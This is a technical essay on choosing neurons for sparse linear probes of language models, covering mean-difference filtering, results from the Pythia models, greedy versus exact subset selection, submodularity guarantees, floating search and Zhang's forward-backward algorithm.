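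The comparison favours large models, because chance inflates the best score from 32 layers more than the best score from 6, but this advantage is probably small with thousands of test examples.

F1 is less informative for two-word phrases such as "social security" because a few neurons can classify nearly every example correctly. A model may still gain from using more neurons, since a wider gap between the phrase and everything else leaves less noise for later layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the logistic loss, the average negative log-likelihood on test data, in four early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. This loss can keep falling even if the classifications stay the same.

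At first, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of neurons $k$, $L(k) \approx c\,k^{-\alpha}$, so each doubling of $k$ reduced it by about the same percentage. After a kink in the curve, adding neurons brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the kink indicates how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

The break can't be purely a count of the neurons assigned to a phrase, because random combinations of neurons also produced one. Their loss followed a power law up to a break too, although it was generally higher. The amount of data or the penalty may also affect where the improvement stops. Every negative example contained one of the phrase's two words in its usual position, so telling the phrase apart from all other text might take more neurons.

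Two kinds of feature gave no sparse result. The first was the presence of particular prefixes and suffixes. Gurnee and colleagues think the model has little need for neurons dedicated to these, because the token's initial vector already contains the information. The second was whether a factual statement is true or false. The researchers had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron that would detect, for example, a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but sparse probes did poorly. Performance kept improving until about $k = 1{,}024$, where accuracy reached 90 percent in the best layer.

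They conclude that the probe detects a pattern of confusion caused by an unexpected ending, not a feature for truth. The sweep is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it, since a truth feature spread over many neurons would produce a similar curve. A probe with 1,024 coefficients also has more capacity to learn the task itself.

The point where the improvement stopped may also be an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues state that in all their experiments they filtered each layer to 1,024 neurons before training probes. If they did so here, the curve ended because no candidate neurons were left, and more neurons might have raised the accuracy further.

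### What the prefilter discards

Adaptive thresholding cannot recover a neuron that the mean-difference filter rejects. The most obvious neurons to be lost this way are those that help only in combination with others, such as neuron 3, which cancels noise in the toy layer used to illustrate the Gaussian probe.

The filter can also reject a neuron that works well alone, because it doesn't account for how much activations vary. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 0.2 higher on positive examples, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. If its activations are Gaussian, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 98 percent of examples correctly. If another neuron averages 0.5 higher but has a standard deviation of 2, the same kind of threshold classifies only 55 percent correctly, yet the filter ranks this neuron higher. Dividing each difference by the standard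 deviation would fix this with almost no extra computation.

Neurons for rare subtypes are at risk for a different reason. If a neuron reaches an activation of 2 on one positive example in fifty and is otherwise inactive, its mean difference is only 0.04. It might detect one kind of athlete perfectly and still miss the shortlist for "athlete". The score's sign is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues describe the usual score as an absolute difference, but the formula in their appendix subtracts the negative average from the positive one without taking the absolute value. A filter that used the formula as written would put neurons that are less active when the feature is present at the bottom of the list.

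The filter is also stricter for larger models. It keeps 1,024 neurons per layer, which is half of the 2,048 in the smallest Pythia model but only 6 percent of the 16,384 in the largest. If useful neurons lie outside the top 1,024, the filter removes more of them from the largest model, and that model's scores at high values of $k$ will be too low relative to the smallest model's. At $k = 1$ the problem is probably minor, since a neuron that predicts a feature well on its own will usually have a large mean difference.

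Without the filter, a halving schedule in the largest model would need only four more fits, at sizes 16,384, 8,192, 4,096 and 2,048. But those four probes would read a total of 30,720 activations per example, compared with 2,047 for the other eleven. This would add a lot of computation across 14,600 searches, but a researcher could run the extra fits for a few features to check whether the filter had removed any neurons that the final probe would have kept.

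## What extra search buys in accuracy

Gurnee and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing neurons in the Pythia models, for probes that read one to eight neurons. Their results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a researcher gains by doing more than scoring each neuron separately.

### One to eight neurons in the Pythia models

The comparison includes three filters, which rank neurons by mean difference, the F-statistic, or the estimated mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label. The F-statistic compares the variance between the two class averages with the variance within the classes. Coefficient ranking trains one logistic probe on all the candidates, with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, and keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients. The exact solver searches for the set of $k$ neurons that gives the best linear support vector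 machine. Gurnee and colleagues then trained a new logistic probe on each selected set. The table gives the average F1 score on test data and the run time.

| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
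| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Coefficient ranking | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact solver | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Most of the improvement over random neurons comes from ranking by mean difference, the fastest filter. With eight neurons, it raises F1 by 0.135 and adds about 0.03 seconds. Coefficient ranking raises F1 by another 0.016 but takes 27 times as long. If these are the times for one probe in one layer, 14,600 searches would take a little over an hour with the mean difference, 32 hours with coefficient ranking and nine days with the exact solver. Mutual information takes about 110 times as long as the mean difference but scores slightly lower at every size.

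Random neurons do better than one might expect, partly because Gurnee and colleagues filtered each layer to 1,024 neurons before comparing the methods, and the random neurons presumably came from that shortlist. Their disadvantage also shrinks as the probe reads more neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which trains probes on neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers, found a similar pattern. On one set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every probe size, most clearly when the probe read very few neurons. On a second dataset, the advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in one model and 128 in another.

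The mean-difference filter beats coefficient ranking with one or two neurons and loses to it from three neurons on. A likely reason is that some neurons are near-copies of others. Near-copies can lower the coefficient of the best single neuron, which matters most when the probe reads only one. With eight neurons, the filter may pick several near-copies of its first choice, which coefficient ranking is less prone to do. Coefficient ranking reaches an F1 of 0.890 with five neurons, while the filter needs eight.

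Searching for the single best neuron seems to gain almost nothing over the filter. With $k = 1$, the exact solver only has to pick the best of its candidates, and it scores 0.831 against the filter's 0.832. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any token. The paper compares two ways to find the feature that best detects a token's first letter. One trains a probe on the model's activations and chooses the feature whose direction is closest to the probe's. The other trains a probe on the features, with a penalty on absolute coefficients, and chooses the feature with the largest positive weight. The results were nearly identical, and the paper suggests that any reasonable method would probably have found the same feature.

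With two classes, ranking by the F-statistic is the same as ranking by the mean difference divided by the standard deviation within classes. Dividing by the standard deviation should move a reliable neuron with a small mean difference up the ranking, yet it did not change the average scores. The neurons may already have been on a common scale, which would make this ranking identical to ranking by mean difference alone. The shortlist may also have removed the neurons that would have benefited, since Gurnee and colleagues built it from mean differences.

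### What the comparison leaves out

None of these methods is a greedy search. The original table includes neither forward selection nor backward elimination, and its "FS" label stands for F-statistic, not forward selection. The table also omits adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues used for their main sweep. The "LR" (logistic regression) row matches the paper's description of ranking a dense probe's coefficients once.

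The exact solver also does not show how well the best possible set would do, because it chose from only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, while the other methods had 1,024 candidates. There are about 537 million sets of eight among 50 neurons and about $3 \times 10^{19}$ among 1,024. A neuron that is useful mainly for cancelling noise would probably not be among those 50. The solver also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached at larger values of $k$, so it could not prove that all its sets were optimal.

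Even a completed proof covers only the support vector machine's training loss at one penalty strength, which Gurnee and colleagues often had to set high to make the solver finish sooner. It does not cover the F1 score of a logistic probe on new data. An exact method can therefore score below a simple coefficient ranking, as it does from six neurons on.

The averages may hide larger differences between methods. Gurnee and colleagues took the score from the best layer for each model and feature, so a good selection of neurons in one layer can hide a poor one in another. They then averaged over more than 700 combinations of model and feature. An average gain of 0.016 could be a small gain everywhere, or a gain of 0.16 for one feature in ten and none for the rest, which would probably matter more to a researcher.

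The table therefore can't show how far greedy search falls short of the optimum. A researcher could measure this in a small experiment that selects eight neurons from 50 candidates. Forward selection would take 372 fits, and the researcher could compare its loss with that of an exact solver that minimizes the same loss on the same candidates and runs until it proves its solution optimal.

These omissions matter for Gurnee and colleagues' advice. The table supports their preference for the mean difference when speed matters most, especially for one or two neurons. They prefer adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$, but the table gives no evidence that it is more accurate. They recommend an exact solver for its guarantee, which applied here only to the shortlist.

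The suggestion to use a fast filter first and a slower method afterwards has more direct support. The exact solver worked this way, and with eight neurons it scored 0.012 higher than the filter alone.

Gurnee and colleagues also write that the top methods are always within 1 percent of each other. With eight neurons, coefficient ranking and the exact solver are that close, but the mean-difference method is 1.6 points behind. For probes of three to eight neurons, coefficient ranking looks worth the compute unless the study needs thousands of searches.

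### Exact and greedy search in simulated data

In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder compared greedy and exact search in linear regression. In their simulations, exact search predicted better than both forward selection and the lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. They also showed that modern optimization software could handle best-subset problems with hundreds or even thousands of inputs, where the accepted limit had been a few dozen.

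Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated and extended these simulations with much noisier data. They generated inputs with a chosen level of correlation, built the target from a few of them and added noise. Each method then chose its number of inputs or its penalty on separate validation data. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise, so the most that any method could explain is

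$$\text{explainable share of variance} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1 + \text{SNR}}$$

They tried ratios from 0.05, where at most 5 percent of the variance is explainable, to 6, where 86 percent is.

Forward selection and exact search predicted about equally well throughout. With 500 examples and 100 inputs, forward selection took 0.8 seconds to build sets of up to 50 inputs, while the exact solver took about two hours. Forward selection had done poorly in the 2016 simulations because Bertsimas and colleagues had chosen its set size with a formula based on the training error. Choosing the size with validation data, as was done for the other methods, removed the disadvantage.

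Whether the lasso or the two subset methods predicted better depended on the noise. In one typical set of simulations, with 100 examples and 10 inputs, the lasso predicted better below a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 (at which 55 percent of the variance is explainable), and the subset methods predicted better above it. With 500 examples and 100 inputs, the crossover came at about 0.42, or 30 percent. With 1,000 inputs and only 50 or 100 examples, the subset methods often did not overtake the lasso even at the highest ratio tested.

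A more thorough search can make predictions worse because it fits the noise more closely. When the data are noisy, many sets fit almost equally well, so a slight change in the training data can change which set fits best and abruptly change the predictions. The lasso also selects inputs, but it shrinks their coefficients towards zero, so its predictions change gradually. When there is little noise, this shrinkage reduces accuracy more than it improves it. The lasso then needs a weak penalty to predict well, which leaves many unnecessary inputs in the model.

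The best method overall was a simplified version of the relaxed lasso, which lets the lasso choose the inputs and then undoes some of the shrinkage:

$$w = \gamma\, w_{\text{lasso}} + (1 - \gamma)\, w_{\text{refit}}$$

Here $w_{\text{refit}}$ holds the coefficients from ordinary least squares on the chosen inputs, and validation data determine $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. In nearly every simulation, this method matched or beat the others, and it took about as long as the lasso. Coefficient ranking in the Pythia study is close to the case $\gamma = 0$, since a probe with an absolute-value penalty chooses the neurons and a new probe then sets their coefficients. With two or more neurons, the ranking's F1 score is within 0.01 of the exact solver's, which fits the simulations.

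Probing tasks probably fall on both sides of the crossover. Whether a passage is in French is easy to predict from a few neurons, so there is little noise for a search to fit. Whether a statement is true is much harder to predict, so a thorough search can overfit more, and a penalty or a simple filter may do better. However, the analogy with regression is loose, and most probing datasets have several examples per candidate neuron, unlike the simulations with 1,000 inputs.

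The simulations do not fully settle how good exact search is, because Hastie and colleagues limited the solver to three minutes for each set size. The solver tracks the best set found so far and a bound on how well any set could do, and it proves a set optimal only when the set's performance matches the bound. With 100 inputs, it proved an average of about 18 of its 50 sets optimal. With 1,000 inputs, it proved fewer than two, including the trivial set of one. It may have found the best set in other cases without proving it, but with 1,000 inputs it may also have needed more time.

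The results also measure prediction, not whether a method finds the inputs that generated the data. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) agrees that the lasso predicts better than exact search in noisy data and worse in clean data. But it notes that the relaxed lasso gets its inputs from the lasso, which is known to be weak at identifying the right ones, while exact search is very good at this when the signal is strong. The paper's method therefore combines exact selection with shrinkage. Two methods with similar F1 scores may still differ in how well they identify the neurons that carry a feature.

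### How recent studies select neurons and features

Most probing studies from 2025 and 2026 use a filter or a single penalized fit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification datasets and ranked sparse-autoencoder features by absolute mean difference. They then trained a logistic probe with an absolute-value penalty on the top 16 or 128 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same method on 113 tasks to compare neurons with transcoder features.

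*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, uses the mean-difference filter from Gurnee and colleagues to select features for detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers from the activations of a ChatGPT model. The autoencoder had about 512,000 features. Tillman and Mossing tuned the number of features to keep and the strength of the penalty jointly, and keeping about 1,000 worked well. *AbsTopK* (2025) and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also select features by mean difference, and *Beyond SAEs* first puts the features on a common scale.

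The filter's success with one to eight neurons does not show that it is a good choice at these larger sizes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary probing methods slightly lowered average performance under standard conditions, and concluded that the autoencoders offer no consistent advantage. They selected the features with a mean-difference filter, so a better selection method might have narrowed the gap, but their results don't establish by how much.

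In a small experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues also pruned features by meaning. A language model described each of the top eight features for a task, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On test data that differed from the training data, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC by 0.024 for the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment. For a third task, recognizing politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Pruning by test performance on the original data might not have found these gains, because a misleading feature can still predict well on that data.

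Studies of neurons often use a penalty to select them. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) first keeps the 131,072 neurons with the highest F-statistics across all layers, then fits a logistic probe with an absolute-value penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to all 9,216 neurons in BERT's 12 layers and keeps those selected in at least 80 percent of 15 runs. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses an elastic net and keeps neurons that appear in more than 60 percent of runs. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) fit probes to between 16 and 256 features and rank each feature by its median position, because the coefficients change with how many features the probe uses.

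These studies use their extra computation to check that a choice of neurons is stable, rather than to search for a better set. Stability is a reasonable concern. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested neurons that an absolute-value penalty had selected as detectors of false answers. The probes still detected false answers in new models and datasets, but the tests indicated that the information could also be found outside the selected neurons.

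No probing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use forward selection or backward elimination on a language model's neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, so there is no recent figure for how much these methods improve on a filter. The closest comparison concerns attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *ATTNPO* (2026) looked for heads that pay more attention to the essential steps of a model's reasoning than to redundant ones. The best single head correctly ranked 95 percent of step pairs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Adding other heads, chosen by ranking or by greedy search, helped only slightly before accuracy levelled off or fell. Because one head was already so accurate, a search could add little, and the result may not carry over to features that need several neurons.

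Some sparse autoencoders use matching pursuit, a greedy search that chooses features one at a time to reconstruct an activation vector. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that this improves reconstruction but has not improved sparse probing. However, the search chooses features only for reconstruction and does not use the label that the probe predicts.

Greedy search has shown a clear benefit in pruning networks themselves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained small networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It then removed neurons one at a time, each time recalculating which removal would raise the training loss least. When the computation was spread over many neurons, this method kept accuracy high with far fewer neurons than were needed when removing those with the smallest outgoing weights. The weights were nearly equal in size, so they gave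 little indication of which neurons mattered. In a probe, greedy selection would probably gain less over a mean-difference filter, because that filter uses the labels.

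## A three-neuron example in which forward selection and pruning disagree

Average F1 scores like those from the Pythia models don't show whether two searches chose the same neurons. Forward selection and pruning can choose different neurons even in a layer of three, with unlimited data and a noiseless target.

### The example in full

Let $A$, $B$ and $N$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The target and the three neurons are

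$$y = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_1 = A, \qquad n_2 = B, \qquad n_3 = \frac{A + B + N}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The first two neurons each carry half of the target and nothing else. The third carries all of it, mixed with the noise $N$. The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a least-squares probe explains. For a single neuron this is the squared correlation with $y$, which is $(1/\sqrt{2})^2 = 0.50$ for $n_1$ and $n_2$ and $(2/\sqrt{6})^2 = 0.67$ for $n_3$. For two neurons that have correlations $b_1$ and $b_2$ with the target and $c$ with each other,

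$$R^2 = \frac{b_1^2 + b_2^2 - 2 b_1 b_2 c}{1 - c^2}$$

Neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ are uncorrelated, so together they reach $0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00$. Neuron $n_3$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$ with each of the others, so pairing it with either one gives $(0.67 + 0.50 - 0.67)/0.67 = 0.75$.

Forward selection starts with $n_3$, the best single neuron. In the second round, adding either $n_1$ or $n_2$ would raise $R^2$ to 0.75, so they tie and the search takes one of them. Pruning starts with a probe on all three neurons, whose coefficients are 0.71, 0.71 and 0. It removes $n_3$ and refits on $n_1$ and $n_2$, which together fit the target perfectly. To reach one neuron, it must then drop $n_1$ or $n_2$, whose coefficients are equal.

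| Neurons kept | Forward selection | Pruning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n_3$: 0.67 | $n_1$ or $n_2$: 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | $n_3$ with $n_1$ or $n_2$: 0.75 | $n_1$ and $n_2$: 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | all: 1.00 | all: 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward selection does better than pruning with one neuron but worse with two. No method that produces nested sets could find the best set at both sizes, because the best pair does not contain the best single neuron. Full backward elimination removes the same neurons as pruning here, since removing $n_3$ from the full set does not worsen the probe's performance.

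Pruning's result depends on the penalty. Suppose the probe minimizes the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty favors $n_3$, because one moderate coefficient on it can replace part of the coefficients on both $n_1$ and $n_2$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.2, $n_3$ has the largest coefficient of the three, so pruning removes $n_1$ or $n_2$ first and follows the same path as forward selection in reverse. That is a heavy penalty for neurons with a variance of 1, but it shows that two researchers who both prune, with different penalties, can disagree for the same reason as one who prunes and one who adds.

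### Three causes of the disagreement

The first cause is that neither search revisits a choice. Once forward selection has chosen all three neurons, $n_3$ is useless, but the procedure has no step that removes it. Pruning discards $n_3$ while $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both present, and it can't restore $n_3$ when only one of them is left.

Second, noise settles ties and near-ties. In a finite sample, either $n_1$ or $n_2$ will look slightly better as a partner for $n_3$. Each is equally likely to do so, so two runs of forward selection on different data will return different pairs half the time. The choice of $n_3$ as the first neuron is safer, since 0.67 is well above 0.50, but it isn't certain. With 100 examples, a standard approximation gives about a 3 percent chance that $n_1$ or $n_2$ has the higher correlation with the target. Forward selection would then start with that neuron, add the other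 and reach 1.00, so the misleading sample would improve the result.

The third cause is that a neuron's value depends on which other neurons the probe reads. The next table gives the increase in $R^2$ from adding a neuron to each possible set of the others.

| Neurons already in the set | Gain from $n_1$ | Gain from $n_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $n_2$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $n_3$ | 0.08 | – |
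| $n_1$ | – | 0.25 |
| $n_2$ and $n_3$ | 0.25 | – |
| $n_1$ and $n_2$ | – | 0 |

Neuron $n_3$ is either the most useful neuron in the layer or useless, depending on which other neurons the probe reads. Forward selection evaluates it by the top row and pruning by the bottom row, and both evaluations are correct. A ranking of neurons from either search therefore depends on both the neurons' usefulness and the order in which the search considered them.

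The two searches here choose neurons that carry different information, and the worse choice loses a quarter of the variance. In the earlier pruning examples the neurons were duplicates, so a search lost nothing by picking either copy.

### When the best pair leaves out the best neuron

Cover (1974) showed that the trouble can arise without correlated noise like that between $n_3$ and the other neurons. Cover constructed two kinds of binary measurement, $E_1$ and $E_2$. With one observation, $E_1$ makes fewer errors than $E_2$. With two observations, a pair of independent copies of $E_2$ is better than one of each, which is better than two copies of $E_1$. The observations are independent given the label, so no measurement cancels noise in another.

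An example with neurons gives the same ordering. Suppose half the passages are French. A balanced neuron is right on 80 percent of French passages and 80 percent of the rest. A selective neuron fires on half of the French passages and no others, so it is right on 75 percent of all passages. There are two neurons of each kind, and all four are independent within each class.

A probe that reads two balanced neurons is still right 80 percent of the time, because it has to guess when they disagree. One neuron of each kind gives 85 percent. Two selective neurons together miss a quarter of the French passages and never fire by mistake, so they give 87.5 percent. Forward selection would take a balanced neuron, add a selective one and stop at 85 percent. Adding the second selective neuron would raise accuracy to 87.5 percent, and the balanced neuron could then be dropped without losing accuracy.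 This case is realistic because neurons that fire rarely but reliably are common enough in language models.

A search that adds one neuron at a time does worst when two neurons determine the target together but are nearly useless alone. Hamilton (1987), in *Sometimes R² > r² + r²*, gives a dataset of 15 observations in which one variable has no correlation with the target and the other has a squared correlation of 0.19, yet the two together predict it perfectly. The second variable is mostly the first with its sign reversed, plus a small share of the target, so adding the two in the right proportion leaves only the target. The 0.19 could be made as close to zero as one likes. Hamilton wrote the note because introductory textbooks implied that correlated variables can only be redundant, and warns in it against forward selection when inputs are correlated.

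Elenberg and colleagues add a decoy to this arrangement. Their three inputs have individual $R^2$ values of 0, $z^2$ and $4z^2$, where $z$ is a small positive number. The first two again predict the target perfectly as a pair. Forward selection takes the third input because it has the highest score, then the second, and ends with

$$R^2 = \frac{5z^2 - 8z^4}{1 - 4z^4}$$

With $z = 0.1$, the three scores are 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and forward selection reaches only 0.049, while the best pair scores 1.00. As $z$ shrinks, forward selection's score goes to zero and the best pair's stays at 1.00. However, the perfect probe has coefficients of about $-10$ and 10, so a little independent noise in either neuron would ruin it. Cases this extreme are probably rare among real neurons, but the noise-cancelling neurons in earlier examples are milder cases.

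A linear probe can benefit from the two neurons only if at least one of them correlates with the target, but a nonlinear probe can benefit even if neither does. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when one of the two neurons is active and the other is not. Each neuron alone gives the probe 50 percent accuracy, while the pair determines the label. The Gaussian probe that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use could detect this pattern, because the two neurons are negatively correlated under one label and positively correlated under the other. But a greedy search would reach the pair only if it selected one of the two first, and any weakly informative neuron would score higher than either.

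### A guarantee for forward selection

Despite these cases, forward selection often does well in practice, and Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, explain why. They ask how much more a group of neurons can add together than its members add separately. For a set $L$ that the search has already chosen and a group $S$ of up to $k$ other neurons, they take the ratio of the two quantities, and then the smallest such ratio:

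$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S}\; \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \left[R^2(L \cup \{j\}) - R^2(L)\right]}{R^2(L \cup S) - R^2(L)}$$

Here $L$ ranges over all subsets of the set that forward selection returns, including the empty one. Das and Kempe call $\gamma$ the submodularity ratio. A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a neuron never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For a submodular function, $\gamma$ is at least 1. A value near 0 means that some group of neurons adds far more together than its members add one at a time. The three-neuron example isn't submodular, since $n_1$ adds 0.08 to $\{n_3\}$ but 0.25 to $\{n_2, n_3\}$ in the table of gains.

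Their theorem says that the $k$ neurons chosen by forward selection satisfy

$$R^2_{\text{greedy}} \ge \left(1 - e^{-\gamma}\right) R^2_{\text{best}}$$

where $R^2_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the best set of the same size. The proof looks at one round at a time. Suppose the current set falls short of the best one by some amount. Adding all of the best set's missing neurons would make up at least that amount. By the definition of $\gamma$, their separate gains add up to at least $\gamma$ times the shortfall, and there are at most $k$ of them, so one must gain at least $\gamma/k$ of it. Forward selection takes the neuron with the largest gain and does at least as well. After $k$ rounds, the remaining shortfall is at most $(1 - \gamma/k)^k$ of the best score, which is never more than $e^{-\gamma}$.

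For the example, $k = 2$ and forward selection returns $n_3$ and, say, $n_1$. With $L = \{n_3\}$ and $S = \{n_1, n_2\}$, each neuron adds 0.083 separately, and together they add 0.333:

$$\gamma = \frac{0.083 + 0.083}{0.333} = 0.5$$

Every other allowed choice of $L$ and $S$ gives 1 or more, so 0.5 is the minimum. The guarantee is $1 - e^{-0.5} = 0.39$, well below the 0.75 that forward selection reaches. The gap comes almost entirely from the first round, where the proof guarantees a gain of a quarter of the shortfall, or 0.25, and the search gains 0.67. In the second round, the search gains exactly the guaranteed amount, a quarter of the remaining 0.33, or 0.083.

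Finding $\gamma$ for a real layer would mean checking an enormous number of groups, so Das and Kempe also give a bound that uses the smallest eigenvalue of the neurons' correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is never larger than $\gamma$, and it is close to zero when some neuron is nearly a combination of others. In the example it is 0.18, which weakens the guarantee to 0.17.

Exact copies of a neuron make the smallest eigenvalue zero, so a bound based on it guarantees nothing in a layer with redundant neurons. But copies don't lower $\gamma$. Each of two copies adds as much alone as both do together, so their separate gains sum to twice their joint gain, a ratio of 2. Only neurons that complement each other lower $\gamma$, as in the cases of Hamilton and of Elenberg and colleagues. In the datasets Das and Kempe tested, the correlation matrices were close to singular, but $\gamma$ was considerably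 larger than the smallest eigenvalue. This fits the good results that greedy searches often give on correlated data.

Das and Kempe also prove a bound for a filter that keeps the $k$ inputs with the highest individual correlations. In the three-neuron example, this bound is 0.63 and forward selection's is 0.39, but both methods choose the same pair, so comparing guarantees doesn't show which method to use. The filter's guarantee weakens as the chosen neurons become more alike, because the filter may select $k$ copies of one neuron. The theorem for forward selection applies only to the fit on the data used in the search. It doesn't cover new data or which neurons the search returns, so a set that reaches 99 percent of the best score could share no neurons with the best set.

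### The guarantee for logistic probes

Das and Kempe's proof uses the formula for $R^2$, which a logistic probe doesn't have. Elenberg and colleagues replace $R^2$ with the gain in log-likelihood over a probe that reads no neurons, and the same theorem then holds with $\gamma$ defined by those gains. Their contribution is a way to bound $\gamma$ without the formula. They show that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{m}{M}$$

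where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the log-likelihood as one moves between sparse probes. The largest curvature limits how quickly the benefit from a single neuron runs out, and the smallest limits how much a whole group can gain at once.

For a logistic probe, each example contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. If a good probe predicts every example with 99 percent confidence, $m/M$ can't be much above 0.04 even for uncorrelated neurons, and the guarantee drops to about 4 percent of the best possible gain. The bound is therefore weakest for the features that are easiest to predict. A penalty on squared coefficients keeps $m$ above zero, but the guarantee then applies to the penalized log-likelihood.

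Elenberg and colleagues also show that if forward selection takes $r$ neurons, its score is at least $1 - e^{-\gamma r/k}$ times that of the best set of $k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, going from $k$ to $2k$ neurons raises this guarantee from 0.39 to 0.63, provided that $\gamma$ doesn't fall as the set grows, which it may. In the three-neuron example, forward selection reaches 1.00 with one extra neuron.

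### Floating search

One way to reduce path dependence is to let the search go back on a choice. Pavel Pudil and colleagues introduced a well-known method that does this, floating search, in 1994. Somol, Pudil and colleagues (1999), in *Adaptive floating search methods in feature selection*, describe its forward version:

1. Add the input that improves the score most.
2. Find the input whose removal harms the score least, and remove it provisionally.
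3. If the smaller set is the best of its size so far, keep it and return to step 2. Otherwise put the input back and return to step 1.

On the three neurons, the search adds $n_3$ and then $n_1$. It keeps both, because removing $n_1$ would only return it to $n_3$ alone, which is no improvement on the best set of size one. If the search stopped at two neurons, it would do no better than forward selection. If it continues, it adds $n_2$ and reaches 1.00. It then removes $n_3$ and finds that $n_1$ and $n_2$ score 1.00, better than the 0.75 it had recorded for pairs. It also has $n_3$ recorded as the best single neuron, so it ends with the best sets of sizes one and two.

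Somol and colleagues therefore recommend running the search some way past the target size before accepting a result. In *Feature Selection* (Jain and Zongker, 1997), floating search came close to the optimum on a 20-input problem designed so that the best sets were not nested. It did worse for small sets, probably because it stopped before it had added and removed enough inputs.

Testing removals takes little computation. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons by forward selection takes 37,175 fits, and continuing to 60 takes another 7,135. Testing for a removal after every addition adds fewer than 2,000, since there are at most 60 neurons to try removing each time. Replacing the removed neurons takes more computation, because each accepted removal sets the search back by one neuron and choosing a replacement takes another round of more than 700 fits. Nobody can predict how many of these rounds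 there will be.

Floating search still adds one neuron at a time, so it can overlook a pair whose members look useless alone. Somol and colleagues' adaptive version tries groups of two, three or more inputs when single steps stop helping. On mammogram data with 65 inputs and sonar data with 60, it found slightly better sets but took much longer. Trying groups soon becomes impractical with more inputs. Jain and Zongker calculate that trying all triples from 500 inputs takes over 20 million evaluations for the first step alone.

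### Zhang's forward-backward algorithm

Zhang (2008), in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models*, illustrates the weakness of forward selection with a drawing that matches the three-neuron example. Two inputs together produce the target exactly, but a third points closer to the target than either of them. Zhang also rejects plain backward elimination for data with far more inputs than examples because, as with the gene data, removing any one input would leave the training error at zero. A layer of 16,384 neurons with a few thousand labelled examples would have this problem.

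Zhang's algorithm, called FoBa, starts from nothing and removes inputs by a rule based on recent progress:

1. Add the input that reduces the error most, refit, and record the reduction. If it is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, undo the addition and stop.
2. For each input in the set, compute how much the error would rise if its coefficient became zero and the others stayed the same.
3. If the smallest rise is at most half of the recorded reduction for the current set size, remove that input, refit and repeat step 2. Otherwise return to step 1.

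In the example, the error starts at 1. Adding $n_3$ reduces it by 0.67, and adding $n_1$ reduces it by a further 0.083. Removing either neuron would now raise the error by at least 0.125, which is more than half of 0.083, so both stay. Adding $n_2$ reduces the error by 0.25, to zero, and leaves $n_3$ with a coefficient of 0, so FoBa removes $n_3$ without raising the error. Removing $n_1$ or $n_2$ would raise the error by 0.5, so FoBa keeps both and stops, since no addition can reduce the error further.

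With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm would stop after $n_3$, because adding a second neuron reduces the error by only 0.083, and it would never reach the larger reduction from the third. A smaller $\varepsilon$ takes more steps, but each addition reduces the error by more than $\varepsilon$, and the half-gain rule lets a removal raise it by at most half of an earlier reduction. The algorithm therefore finishes within $2/\varepsilon$ steps if the error starts at 1.

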